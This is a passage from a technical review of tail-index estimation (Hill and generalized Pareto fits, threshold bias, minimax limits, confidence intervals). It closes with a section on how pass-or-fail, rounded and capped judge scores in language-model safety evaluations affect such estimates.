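Both the factor of 6 and the division of δ substantially increase the number of exceedances needed. For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, log(4|K|/δ) is about 8.96. According to the paper, 36 times this number, or about 320 exceedances, is enough to meet the condition in step 3. Solving the inequality with the explicit formula gives 105, and using the exact Gamma quantile lowers this to a little over 60. But these are only the smallest values of k that the rule will consider. The error bound gives no information until k* reaches about 750, where V falls below 1/6.

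Guaranteeing a relative error of at most 50% requires V to be 1/18 and k* to be about 6,100. That is 61% of the sample, and the bias at that depth must still be no larger than the chance error. An evaluator who knew that the bias was zero at a fixed k would need only 51 exceedances for the same guarantee. Most of the increase comes from the smaller V, which alone raises the requirement to about 3,000. Spreading δ over 97 candidates then doubles it. Using the exact Gamma quantile would reduce 6,100 to about 4,300, which still extends far beyond the tail. Guaranteeing an error of at most 20% would take about 24,000 exceedances, more than the set contains.

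### Guaranteed and simulated errors

If a tail were Pareto down to the 6,100th largest score, the standard error there would be about 1.3% of ξ, but the guaranteed error bound is 50%. The bound is so loose because the proof has to allow for unfavourable samples at every step. It treats the 97 estimates as if each could fail separately, although neighbouring candidates share about nine tenths of their exceedances. It also adds up the errors at full size, although they partly cancel in most samples.

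Lederer and colleagues tested the rule on 500 simulated samples from each of 11 distributions and compared it with two earlier rules. The older one, by Drees and Kaufmann, relies on an assumption about how fast the bias vanishes. Boucheron and Thomas proposed the other in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity* (2015) to avoid that assumption. The table shows the root-mean-square error as a percentage of ξ for six of the distributions at N = 10,000.

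| Distribution | Lederer and colleagues | Boucheron and Thomas | Drees and Kaufmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, ξ = 0.67 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Power law with gaps, ξ = 0.5 | 10 | 17 | 37 |
| Fréchet, ξ = 1 | 25 | 8 | 5 |
| Fréchet shifted by 10, ξ = 1 | 35 | 19 | 13 |
| Pareto times a logarithm, ξ = 0.5 | 46 | 21 | 21 |
| Stable, ξ = 0.50 | 51 | 69 | 68 |

The new rule does best on some badly behaved distributions but clearly worse on the well-behaved Fréchet distribution. It tends to choose large values of k. For the Fréchet, it used 6,216 scores on average, while Boucheron and Thomas found that the best fixed k was about 1,155, with an error of 3.6%. The rule can fail badly in smaller samples. At N = 1,000, its error on the Fréchet was 80%, against 14% for Boucheron and Thomas's rule.

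These simulations also used δ = 0.9, at which the theorem guarantees its error bound with a probability of only 10%. A smaller δ would give a stronger guarantee, but Lederer and colleagues recommend a high value because smaller ones often make the rule stop too late. The simulations are evidence of how the rule typically behaves on these distributions, but they don't establish a bound on its error.

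The 2015 rule of Boucheron and Thomas has the same problem in a stronger form. They treat the Hill estimate as a smooth function of independent exponential variables and apply an inequality that limits how far such functions deviate from their mean. This works for tails that are not exactly Pareto, but the variance in the resulting bound is at least four times ξ²/k. Their rule accepts a candidate k if its estimate differs from the estimate at each smaller i by at most r ξ̂(i)/√i. In their theorem, r depends on constants for which they give only upper limits. With the constants set to those limits, r is above 450 at N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and the error bound is more than nine times ξ, even if k equals N.

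In their simulations, they replaced r with √(2.1 log log N), which is about 2.2. The rule's errors were between 1.4 and 3.6 times those of the best fixed k, depending on the distribution. They acknowledge that their theoretical risk bounds are "reassuring guidelines". Even the best fixed k may give a poor estimate. For Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, the best k for 10,000 observations was 15, and the error was still 53%.

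### Errors in one direction

A two-sided bound does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, but their consequences differ. Gösgens and colleagues start from this difference. They work with α = 1/ξ and note that overestimating α by a fraction θ makes the estimated probability of a score x times the threshold too low by a factor of x^(θα). With ξ = 0.5 and α overestimated by 20%, the estimated probability of a score 100 times the threshold would be about six times too small. The error to guard against is therefore overestimating α, which means underestimating the tail index ξ.

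For an exact Pareto tail they give a bound on this error that holds at every k. The probability that the Hill estimate is at or below (1 − θ)ξ is at most

e^(−k f(θ)), where f(θ) = −θ − log(1 − θ).

At θ = 0.2, f is 0.023, and 130 exceedances keep the probability of an underestimate of 20% or more to 5%. For an underestimate of 10% or more, the same probability takes about 560 exceedances, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 1,290. An overestimate of 20% is somewhat more likely than an underestimate of the same size, and keeping its probability to 5% takes about 170 exceedances. These bounds are again conservative. Under the exact Gamma distribution, 62 exceedances are enough to keep the probability of a 20% underestimate to 5%.

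The same calculation gives a cautious estimator. If the tail is exactly Pareto, dividing the Hill estimate from 130 exceedances by 0.8 gives a number that falls below the true ξ at most 5% of the time. This estimate is deliberately biased upward and centres on 1.25ξ. Gösgens and colleagues consider estimators that use the same k scores and whose results do not depend on the unit of measurement. They prove that, in large samples, none of these can have less bias and still make the probability of underestimation shrink as fast.

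For other power-law tails, the result is asymptotic. As k grows and k/N shrinks, the ratio of the logarithm of the error probability to −k f(θ) approaches 1. Kevei and Viharos restate an earlier version of this theorem, which required a continuous distribution, and Gösgens and colleagues remove that requirement. But how large k and N must be before the limit is accurate depends on the distribution, so the theorem gives an evaluator no guarantee for a particular set of outputs.

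### What the Hill estimator assumes

The variance of the Hill estimate is about ξ²/k, and that of the GPD estimate is (1 + ξ)²/k. For the same precision, the GPD therefore needs 36 times as many exceedances at ξ = 0.2, nine times as many at ξ = 0.5, and four times as many at ξ = 1. For a 95% interval of ±0.1 around ξ = 0.5, the large-sample formulas give 96 exceedances for Hill and 864 for the GPD. The explicit finite-sample bound guarantees the same margin from about 260 exceedances, which is still fewer than the GPD's large-sample formula gives.

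The difference arises because the Hill estimator assumes an exact Pareto tail above the threshold u. Under that assumption, an excess over u is larger than y with probability (1 + y/u)^(−1/ξ). This is a GPD with scale σ = ξu, so the threshold fixes the ratio ξ/σ at 1/u. With that ratio fixed, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is the average of log(1 + y/u) over the excesses, which is exactly the Hill estimate. Hill is more precise than fitting both GPD parameters as long as the true ratio is 1/u.

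The small standard error is misleading when the Hill estimate is wrong. Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution starting at zero, so that ξ = 0. At the 95th percentile, Hill estimates centre on 0.26, and with 100 exceedances the nominal standard error is 0.026, which makes the estimate appear to be ten standard errors from zero. At the 99th percentile, the estimates still centre on 0.18. The Hill estimate is positive unless all the scores are tied, so it cannot show whether the tail index is positive, zero or negative.

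The Hill estimator also needs a positive threshold, as *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) notes, and its estimate depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 10 to every score changes every ratio in the Hill formula but leaves the excesses, and therefore the GPD fit, unchanged. In the simulations, shifting the Fréchet distribution reduced the average k chosen by the Drees–Kaufmann rule from 1,665 to 68 and raised the error from 5% to 13%. Severity scores often have no natural zero. The threshold in Zhou's pilot, for example, was about −3.2 or less in log-odds, and the logarithm of a ratio to a negative threshold is either undefined or meaningless. The Hill estimator is a good choice when there is a separate reason to expect a power law in the score itself. Otherwise, it is worth accepting the GPD's larger variance to avoid assuming a power law.

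### What exists for maximum likelihood

No explicit finite-sample bound seems to have been published for the GPD's maximum-likelihood estimate, at least none comparable to those for Hill. The main result is for large samples. Drees, Ferreira and de Haan prove in *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* that the estimate is then approximately normal, even when the excesses follow a GPD only approximately. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) adds that the usual likelihood theory does not cover this approximate case, and that the normal distribution is centred on the wrong value unless the analyst corrects for bias.

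Even basic questions about large samples stayed open for a long time. Earlier proofs showed that a good solution exists close to the true parameters, but a computer searches the whole parameter space and might settle on another peak of the likelihood. *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction* (2023) describes the consistency of the overall maximum, meaning its convergence to the true parameters, as an open question, and derives large-sample bounds on the whole likelihood surface to answer it.

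For ξ above −1/2, *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2023) bounds the approximation error, which is the distance between the true distribution of the excesses and the GPD, from above and below. Both bounds are constant multiples of a function that describes how fast the tail approaches the GPD. The theorem proves that the constants exist but does not give their values, so the bounds describe how the error shrinks as the threshold rises, but not how large it is at the 95th percentile.

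Simulation can largely replace a theorem for bounding chance error alone. If the excesses follow an exact GPD, rescaling them does not affect the estimate of ξ, so the distribution of the estimate depends only on ξ and k. An evaluator can draw several thousand samples of k excesses with σ = 1, fit each one, and count how often the estimate misses the true ξ by more than a chosen margin. Repeating this over the plausible range of ξ gives the error at the actual k, with accuracy limited by the number of simulated samples. The simulation also reveals failures of the fitting software, which a theorem about the estimator would not cover.

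## Threshold bias and the total sample size

Simulating from an exact GPD measures only sampling error, not threshold bias. A low threshold gives many exceedances and a small standard error, but the estimate then converges to a value other than the tail index.

### The normal distribution as a test case

The normal distribution has ξ = 0 in the limit, so the error is easy to see. The shape of its tail at a given level comes from the reciprocal hazard

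h(u) = P(score > u)/f(u),

where f is the density. Papastathopoulos and Tawn use h(u) to scale the excesses over u. For an exact GPD, h is a straight line with slope ξ. For other distributions it bends, and they cite a 1986 result of Pickands that the slope h′(u) tends to ξ exactly when the excesses approach a GPD in a strong sense that includes their density. The slope at u is the local shape of the tail. For the standard normal distribution it equals u·h(u) − 1.

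| Quantile level q | Threshold u | Local shape h′(u) | Approximate centre of GPD fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.64 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

The last column gives the calculated values around which maximum-likelihood estimates fall in samples of practical size. These values are closer to zero than the local shape because the fit uses all the data above u, and the slope flattens higher up.

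For a target difference of 0.10, sampling error alone requires 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 outputs with the threshold at the 95th percentile. If the scores are normally distributed, the tail-index estimate would then be about −0.12, with a standard error of 0.02 and a 95% interval from −0.16 to −0.08. Most evaluators would conclude from that interval that the scores have an upper limit, although normally distributed scores have none.

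If both models have normal scores, the bias is the same for each and cancels. It does not cancel when the distributions have different shapes below the far tail. Exponential scores, like normal scores, have ξ = 0, but their excesses follow a GPD exactly at every threshold. At the 95th percentile, the estimated tail indices for exponential and normal scores therefore differ by 0.12 on average. With 1,570 exceedances from each model, the difference is statistically significant about 95% of the time, even though the true tail indices are equal.

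Raising the threshold reduces the bias very slowly. The local shape comes within 0.05 of zero only when the threshold is so high that about one output in 60,000 exceeds it. Collecting 1,570 exceedances at that threshold would take nearly 100 million outputs.

The limiting value of ξ may not be the right target. The fit with ξ = −0.12 puts the 99.99th percentile of the normal distribution at 3.70, close to the true value of 3.72. An exponential tail with the same mean excess has the correct limiting index, ξ = 0, but puts that percentile at 4.24. The fitted index is therefore more accurate a short way beyond the threshold, even though it differs from the limit. It fails much further out because the fitted tail ends near 5.6, while the normal distribution has no upper limit.

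### The second-order parameter and the best k

For many tails, the bias shrinks as a power of the share of outputs above the threshold:

bias ≈ b(k/N)^|ρ|.

Here b is a constant that depends on the distribution, and ρ is the second-order parameter, a number at or below zero. With ρ = −1, halving the share k/N halves the bias. With ρ = −1/2, it takes a quarter of the share. For power-law tails, the usual route to this formula is to assume that

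P(score > x) = Cx^(−1/ξ)(1 + Dx^(ρ/ξ) + smaller terms),

so that ρ says how quickly the second term dies out.

The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias. Write v for ξ² with the Hill estimator or (1 + ξ)² with a GPD fit. The sum to minimise is

v/k + b²(k/N)^(2|ρ|).

A larger k lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

k* = (v/(2|ρ|b²))^(1/(1+2|ρ|)) · N^(2|ρ|/(1+2|ρ|)).

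At k*, the squared bias equals the variance divided by 2|ρ|, so the bias and the standard deviation both shrink in proportion to 1/√k*. The total error therefore shrinks as N^(−|ρ|/(1+2|ρ|)), more slowly than the N^(−1/2) error of an ordinary average.

Halving the error takes four times as many exceedances. The bias must also halve, which requires cutting the share k/N by a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|). The total number of outputs must therefore grow by a factor of 4 × 2^(1/|ρ|), which is 8 at ρ = −1 and 16 at ρ = −1/2.

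| ρ | Best k grows as | Error shrinks as | Outputs needed to halve the error | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval at k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | N^(4/5) | N^(−2/5) | 5.7 times | 92% |
| −1 | N^(2/3) | N^(−1/3) | 8 times | 89% |
| −1/2 | N^(1/2) | N^(−1/4) | 16 times | 83% |
| −1/4 | N^(1/3) | N^(−1/6) | 64 times | 71% |

The last column matters for confidence intervals because the k that minimises the error, k*, leaves a bias comparable to the standard error, and the usual interval is calculated as if that bias were zero. An evaluator who wants 95% coverage has to either use fewer than k* exceedances, which widens the interval, or allow for the bias explicitly.

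Boucheron and Thomas give the constant in k* for the Hill estimator, following Hall and Welsh. For the Fréchet distribution, where ρ = −1, the formula gives k* = 2N^(2/3). With 10,000 observations, k* is about 930 and the error is 4.0%, close to the 1,155 and 3.6% from their simulations. Student's t with 10 degrees of freedom has ρ = −0.2, which explains why its best k was only 15 out of 10,000 and means that halving the error takes 128 times as many observations.

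For the normal distribution, ρ is zero and the power formula does not apply. The bias shrinks roughly as 1/(2 log(N/k)), so halving it requires squaring N/k. For example, the local shape is −0.13 when one output in 100 exceeds the threshold and −0.06 when one in 10,000 does.

### A limit on every estimator

A cleverer estimator might seem able to beat these rates. Hall and Welsh proved in 1984 that none can over a certain class of power-law tails. Novak (2014), in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of inference on heavy tails*, restates the result. The class contains the distributions on the positive numbers with density

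f(x) = cαx^(−α−1)(1 + s(x)), where |s(x)| ≤ Ax^(−βα).

Here α is 1/ξ, β corresponds to |ρ|, and α and c each lie within a fixed distance ε of given values. The function s is the departure from an exact Pareto tail, and the class limits only its size. Let z be any error margin that shrinks with N. If, for every A, the worst-case probability over the class that an estimator misses α by z or more goes to zero, then z must shrink more slowly than N^(−β/(2β+1)). This is the same exponent as in the balance of bias and variance.

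Novak's proof uses only two distributions: an exact Pareto, and one that matches it up to some high level and then continues with a slightly different index. The change in index is hard to detect if the level is high, because few outputs lie above it, or if the change is small, even with many outputs. The class allows a larger change only if it starts at a lower level. At the critical size, no test can reliably tell which distribution produced the N outputs, so every estimator is sometimes off by at least half the gap between the two indices.

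Novak's bound holds at finite N. For 10,000 outputs, β = 1 and ξ = 0.5, the construction allows a second distribution that follows the Pareto up to the 95th percentile, where its index drops from 0.5 to 0.488. For at least one of the two distributions, any estimator has at least a 23% chance of being off by about 1.2% of ξ or more. This 1.2% is well below the Hill estimator's error of a few percent in comparable simulations. Lower bounds of this kind establish how the error must scale with N but are a poor guide to its size.

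Novak also summarises two later results. Pfanzagl considered distributions so close to a given one that the probabilities they assign to whole samples of size N differ by at most ε. Their tail indices can still differ by an amount of order N^(−β/(2β+1)), and no estimator converges faster than this rate uniformly over these distributions. Drees derived the smallest worst-case risk that affine estimators can achieve in large samples, assuming that the index lies in an interval of fixed length.

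### The price of not knowing ρ

The best k depends on ρ, which evaluators don't know. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient*, ask what this ignorance costs. They assume only that

|P(score > x) − Cx^(−α)| ≤ C′x^(−α(1+β)),

which caps the departure from a power law without fixing its form. No estimator of β is consistent over this whole class. Even so, they construct an estimator of the tail index that does not use β and whose error is of order

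(N/log log N)^(−β/(2β+1)),

and they prove that no estimator can do better uniformly.

At N = 10,000, log log N is about 2.2. Ignoring constants, not knowing ρ has the same effect as losing a little over half the outputs, and at ρ = −1 it raises the error by about 30%. The factor log log N grows very slowly, reaching 2.6 at a million outputs.

The proof replaces Novak's single alternative with many.

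1. Start from an exact Pareto tail.
2. Build M alternatives, where M is between half of log N and twice log N. Each follows the Pareto up to its own level and then has a slightly heavier tail. The later the change begins, the larger it is, and the smaller the β of that alternative.
3. Make each change as large as possible while the N outputs carry, on average, at most half of log M units of information about which alternative is true.
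4. Apply Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. Picking out one of M equally likely candidates takes about log M units, so any procedure names the wrong one at least a quarter of the time.
5. The M tail indices are far enough apart that a sufficiently accurate estimate would identify the right one. Such an estimate therefore cannot exist for all of them.

A test can detect a single alternative once the sample carries more than a fixed amount of information. With M alternatives, the sample can carry about log M, which is roughly log log N, before a test succeeds, so larger changes can go undetected.

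Carpentier and Kim prove the lower bound for samples of more than about nine million outputs. Boucheron and Thomas have a shorter proof that works from about 1,100 outputs, but with a very small constant. For a tail with ρ = −1 and 10,000 outputs, their lower bound on the error is only 0.06% of ξ.

The same factor appears in rules that compare estimates across thresholds, including the 2025 rule of Lederer and colleagues. The largest standardised chance error over all k grows like √(2 log log N), even for an exact Pareto tail. Boucheron and Thomas note that a rule with a tolerance below this level will probably treat chance error as bias and stop at a k that is far too small.

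Hall and Welsh showed in 1985 that if the two-term expansion holds, one can estimate the best k from the data, and the resulting tail-index estimate is asymptotically as good as if ρ were known. But the theorem applies to each distribution separately and gives no single sample size that is large enough for all of them.

### Honest confidence intervals

Statisticians call a 95% confidence interval honest over a class of distributions if, at the same sample size for every distribution in the class, it covers the true value at least 95% of the time.

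No useful interval is honest over all power-law tails. This follows from a construction that Gösgens and colleagues use, in which a tail's index changes far beyond the data. Suppose the original index is 0.5 and the altered one is 3. An honest interval must contain 3 at least 95% of the time under the altered tail. It must then contain 3 nearly as often under the original tail, because the two tails almost always produce the same samples. Moving the change further out makes the difference in coverage as small as we like, so the interval must contain 3 at least 95% of the time under the original tail too. The same argument works for any positive number, so the interval must contain each positive number at least 95% of the time, whatever the true index is.

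Useful intervals therefore need an assumed limit on the bias. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, consider tails whose departure from an exact Pareto stays under a bound of the form At^|ρ|, where t is the share of outputs above the level in question. They prove that if an interval keeps its stated coverage for every tail in this family, its expected length in large samples is at least a constant times the worst bias that the Hill estimator can have within the family. This holds even when the data are exactly Pareto, because the interval must also cover the tail indices of other tails in the family that the data cannot reliably distinguish from an exact Pareto.

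Their solution is to add the largest assumed bias to the half-width. As a rule of thumb, they use Student's t as a reference and assume a bias of up to 10% of ξ. For an estimate of 0.5 from 100 exceedances, this raises the half-width from 0.10 to 0.15. With 10,000 exceedances, it rises from 0.01 to 0.06. As long as the assumed bias stays at 10%, the half-width cannot fall below 0.05, however many exceedances are used. The 10% is a convention, and their theorem implies that replacing it with a value estimated from the data would require further assumptions.

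They also tabulate the larger critical values needed for looking at several thresholds. An interval that must hold at every k within a factor of two needs 2.54 instead of 1.96. For a factor of ten, it needs 2.85, which takes about twice as many exceedances as 1.96 to give the same width.

When ρ is unknown, an ideal interval would be honest for slowly converging tails and shorter when convergence is fast. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient in a wide second order*, prove that no interval can do this over the whole class, even if |ρ| has only two candidate values, β₀ and a smaller β₁. Tails that satisfy the β₀ condition also satisfy the β₁ condition. Shortening the interval safely would require a test of whether the tail satisfies the β₀ condition, but some tails violate it by too little for any test to detect.

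Removing those tails makes the interval possible. Carpentier and Kim measure the distance between two tails by the largest gap between their probabilities after multiplying both by x^α. The excluded zone around the subset must be at least of order N^(−β₁/(2β₁+1)) wide, and a zone wider by a factor of log N is enough. An evaluator who won't exclude any tails can still use the longer interval for β₁, given an upper limit on C′. That interval is honest, but it doesn't get shorter when the tail is well behaved.

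### How much nested estimates differ by chance

Most threshold checks compare estimates from a lower and a higher threshold. To judge a difference, an evaluator needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. The k_low outputs above the lower threshold include all k_high outputs above the higher one, so the two estimates are correlated.

The Hill estimator makes the calculation easy. Sort the scores from the largest down. Boucheron and Thomas write the estimate at k as the average of the first k terms i·log(Xᵢ/Xᵢ₊₁), which for an exact Pareto tail are independent exponential variables with mean ξ and variance ξ². The covariance between an average of the first k_high terms and an average of the first k_low terms is ξ²/k_low. The variance of their difference is therefore

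ξ²/k_high + ξ²/k_low − 2ξ²/k_low = ξ²(1/k_high − 1/k_low).

For GPD fits, the same form follows from efficiency. If the excesses over the lower threshold follow a GPD with ξ above −1/2, the maximum-likelihood estimate from all k_low exceedances has the smallest possible variance in large samples. It must then be uncorrelated with the difference between the two estimates, since otherwise adding a small multiple of that difference would improve it. So the variance of the higher-threshold estimate is the variance of the lower-threshold estimate plus the variance of the difference, and

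Var(difference) ≈ (1 + ξ)²(1/k_high − 1/k_low).

Suppose ξ = 0 and the thresholds are at the 95th and 99th percentiles. With 2,000 outputs, the counts above the thresholds are 100 and 20, and the difference between the two estimates of ξ has a standard deviation of 0.20, so the estimates can differ by 0.39 without indicating bias. With 10,000 outputs, the counts are 500 and 100 and the standard deviation is 0.09.

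Estimates at neighbouring thresholds differ much less because they share most of their data. With 500 and 400 exceedances, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.022, a third of the 0.067 expected if the two estimates were independent. Checking whether their confidence intervals overlap is therefore a very weak test of bias.

### Tools for choosing and checking a threshold

A stability plot shows the estimate of ξ against the threshold u, usually alongside the modified scale σ − ξu. Both are constant if the GPD is exact, so analysts look for the threshold where the estimates stop drifting. The plot shows bias that changes quickly, as when the threshold cuts into the main body of the scores, but not bias that changes slowly. For normal scores, the centre of the ξ estimates moves by only about 0.03 between the 95th and 99th percentiles, and the variance formula implies that detecting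 this shift with 80% power takes roughly half a million outputs. In smaller samples, the plot looks level at the wrong value. Papastathopoulos and Tawn add that two plausible thresholds sometimes give significantly different extreme quantiles, which leaves the choice to the analyst's judgement.

Goodness-of-fit tests, such as the Anderson–Darling test, compare the observed excesses with the fitted GPD. They can reveal clumps, gaps or a mixture of two kinds of output above the threshold. Because the GPD is fitted to the same data, the critical values have to come from tables or simulations that allow for the fitting. The tests check whether a GPD fits the observed excesses, not whether its ξ is the limiting one. For example, the top 5% of a normal distribution is extremely close to a GPD with ξ = −0.12, although the limiting ξ is 0. We calculate that even the best possible test between those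 two curves needs roughly 9,000 exceedances for 80% power, and a general-purpose test needs more. With 1,570 exceedances, the fitted GPD would most likely pass the test even though the confidence interval for ξ would exclude the true value. A pass at a small k is even weaker evidence that the estimate is close to the limiting ξ.

Choosing the threshold by a fixed rule instead of by eye makes the choice reproducible and lets a simulation include it. Rules that compare estimates across k detect drift above a set tolerance but leave any smaller bias in place. Other methods, several of which Papastathopoulos and Tawn cite, treat the threshold as an unknown parameter in a model of all the scores. The interval can then reflect uncertainty about the threshold, but the model for the ordinary scores also affects the tail estimate.

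Papastathopoulos and Tawn instead extend the fitted family with a parameter κ that changes the GPD's shape near the threshold but not its tail index. In the simplest version, the probability that an excess is at most y is the GPD probability raised to the power κ, so κ = 1 gives the ordinary GPD. An estimate of κ far from 1 is evidence that the threshold is too low for a GPD. The extended model can also use a lower threshold, with estimates that vary less from one threshold to the next. It handles only the departures from the GPD that κ can describe, and at a fixed k the extra parameter makes the estimate of ξ noisier, so the gain has to come from the additional exceedances that a lower threshold provides.

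Bias correction estimates b and ρ and subtracts the leading bias term, which allows a larger k for the same bias when the two-term expansion is accurate. But Carpentier and Kim prove that merely rounding a variable that satisfies this expansion to an evenly spaced grid takes it outside the two-term class whenever |ρ| is greater than ξ. In the wider class they construct for intervals, β can be estimated, but the error shrinks only like 1/log N.

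The correction is also weakest when the bias shrinks slowly as the threshold rises, because it relies on how the estimate changes with the threshold. With ρ = −1, moving from the top 5% of scores to the top 1% removes four fifths of the bias, which leaves a visible trend to extrapolate. With ρ = −0.1, the same move removes only about 15%. The remaining 85% is present at both thresholds and is almost impossible to separate from ξ using the data.

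## How scoring and sampling of model outputs change the count

The calculations so far assume that severity scores are continuous and that outputs are independent draws from one population. Language-model evaluations often break both assumptions, and some produce data that contain no information about the tail index.

### Pass-or-fail results and ratings

Red-team evaluations usually report an attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful. Each output then scores 0 or 1, which records whether it crossed the judge's threshold but not by how much. All successes have the same excess, so 10,000 of them help to estimate how often outputs cross the threshold but give no more information about ξ than ten do.

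Often the judge gives a graded score and the evaluator reduces it to a pass or a fail. Angell and colleagues use the StrongREJECT judge, a language model fine-tuned to grade harmful answers as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. The original grades would still be too coarse to fit a tail. Only two possible scores lie above a threshold of 0.5, so the fit can use only one number, the share of exceedances with the top score. The GPD has two parameters, and many pairs of σ and ξ match that share exactly. A fit needs at least three distinct values above the threshold, and checking the fit needs at least four.

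Ratings also lack a natural spacing. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judge models, people rated outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The step from 4 to 5 need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. Relabelling the top level as 10 would make the tail look heavier without changing any judgement.

Counts have a natural unit, and with enough data even a few categories can be informative. In *Discrete Extremes*, Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) fitted a discrete version of the GPD to the number of children per birth in the United States, with five categories from single births to quintuplets or more. They estimated ξ at 0.06, and both ends of the 90% interval also round to 0.06. But they had data on about 81 million births, and they note that the method needs more study when the threshold is such a small integer.

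### Rounded scores and ties

Judge scores on a finer scale can still be coarse in practice. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge model score four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts, and 67% of pairwise comparisons were tied.

Ties can make a maximum-likelihood fit fail. The GPD density at an excess of zero is 1/σ, so if many excesses are exactly zero, shrinking σ towards zero raises the likelihood without limit, as long as ξ is large enough that the other excesses don't cancel the gain. Hitz and colleagues simulated this with samples of 8,000 from a distribution with ξ = 0.5, rounded down to whole numbers. About 700 observations in each sample reached the threshold.

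| Fit | Average estimate of ξ | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPD, unrounded data | 0.49 | 95% |
| GPD, rounded data | 8.27 | 0% |
| GPD, rounded data with a half-unit correction | 0.37 | 22% |
| Discrete GPD, rounded data | 0.49 | 95% |

The discrete GPD works because it uses the probability of each rounding interval instead of the density at a point. If F̄(y) is the GPD probability of an excess above y, an excess recorded as j units has probability F̄(j) − F̄(j + 1). In the simulation, the interval for ξ was 0.23 wide, compared with 0.22 for unrounded data.

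With the correct likelihood, rounding therefore costs little unless the steps are large. For a rounding step d and ξ = 0, the Fisher information of the discrete GPD implies that the required number of exceedances grows by a factor of

(sinh(x)/x)⁴, where x = d/(2σ)

and sinh is the hyperbolic sine. A step of half of σ requires 4% more exceedances, and a step equal to σ requires 18% more. At 2σ the requirement nearly doubles, and at 3σ it is about four times as large.

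If the steps are very small, the ordinary GPD is good enough. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* reports simulations in which a rounding step of 1% of the 90th percentile had little or no effect on the results. Larger steps can change even the sign of the estimated ξ. Hitz and colleagues fitted the lengths of 2,875 French words with 15 or more letters, where the step was one letter and σ was about 1.4 letters. The discrete GPD gave ξ = 0.02, with a 90% interval from −0.01 to 0.06. The ordinary GPD with a half-unit correction gave −0.04, with an interval entirely below zero.

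Ties also limit the choice of threshold, as *An extended generalized Pareto regression model for count data* (2022) mentions. In a Poisson distribution with mean 1, 8.0% of values are 3 or more and 1.9% are 4 or more. No threshold selects the top 5%, and raising the threshold from 3 to 4 removes about three quarters of the exceedances.

### Scores with a ceiling

A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a positive limiting ξ, because a power-law tail gives some probability to every level above 1. Estimates at ordinary thresholds can still be positive, as in Zhou's pilot. The ceiling is 25 times a threshold of 0.04, which leaves enough room for a power law to describe most of the exceedances. But the fitted tail continues past the ceiling, so extrapolating it gives toxicity probabilities greater than 1.

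According to Zhou's Proposition 1, if a share ε of outputs score exactly the maximum, B, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the tail index ξ approaches −1 as the threshold u rises towards B. Among outputs with a score S above u, the share scoring B is ε/P(S > u), which approaches 1 as u approaches B.

The extreme case shows why. Suppose every excess equals m = B − u. For a given ξ above −1, the likelihood is highest at σ = m, where the density at the excess is

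(1 + ξ)^(−(1 + ξ)/ξ)/m.

This is 0.25/m at ξ = 1, 0.37/m at ξ = 0 and 0.5/m at ξ = −0.5, and it approaches 1/m as ξ approaches −1. The likelihood is therefore highest at the lowest ξ available. At ξ = −1 the fitted tail ends exactly at the ceiling. Since the likelihood has no maximum for ξ below −1, the estimate depends on where the fitting software stops searching.

Zhou only sketches a proof, and the result describes a limit as the threshold approaches the ceiling. Zhou argues that the same mechanism applies to classifiers whose scores cluster just below 1 without reaching it, but does not prove this case separately. The mechanism is still convincing, and the pile-up need not be large. For example, if 12% of the exceedances sit at the ceiling and the rest follow a GPD with ξ = −0.5 that ends there, the best fit in large samples with ξ no lower than −1 is ξ = −1.

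When many outputs share the maximum score, raising the threshold, the usual remedy for bias, increases their share of the exceedances. If 0.5% of all outputs have the maximum score, they make up 10% of the exceedances at the 95th percentile and 50% at the 99th. The limit theorem also fails for a distribution with a positive probability at its maximum, so there is no true ξ for the estimate to approach. An estimate near −1 from a capped score is best read as a sign that the scorer has saturated.

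One remedy is to treat saturated scores as censored, recording only that they are at or above some level, such as 0.99. Hitz and colleagues handled births of five or more children this way. Censoring keeps the saturated outputs in the count, but they no longer help distinguish one kind of far tail from another.

### The choice of scale

Another remedy is to replace each score s with its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. This removes the ceiling but changes what ξ measures. Zhou recommends the logit for classifiers that return probabilities, but doesn't claim that it is the only suitable transform or the best one.

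*Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan, 2010) gives an example using weekly maxima of wave height in the North Sea. The heights gave ξ = −0.12 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.06), which implies an upper limit on the waves. The squares of the same heights, which are proportional to the drag force on an offshore structure, gave ξ = 0.11 (0.04 to 0.19), which implies a power-law tail. The estimated height of a once-in-a-century wave was 14.7 metres from the heights and 16.3 metres from the squares.

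Shifting or rescaling the scores leaves ξ in a GPD fit unchanged, but other transforms can alter it. If h is again the reciprocal hazard and T is a smooth increasing transform, the local shape changes from h′(s) to

h′(s) + h(s)·T″(s)/T′(s).

For a positive power λ, the second term is (λ − 1)h(s)/s, which agrees with the result of Wadsworth and colleagues. The power changes a positive limiting ξ to λξ. It leaves a limiting ξ of zero or below the same, but estimates at any practical threshold still change, as they did for the waves.

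Now take a score S between 0 and 1 whose probability of coming within ε of the ceiling is

P(S > 1 − ε) ≈ ε^a

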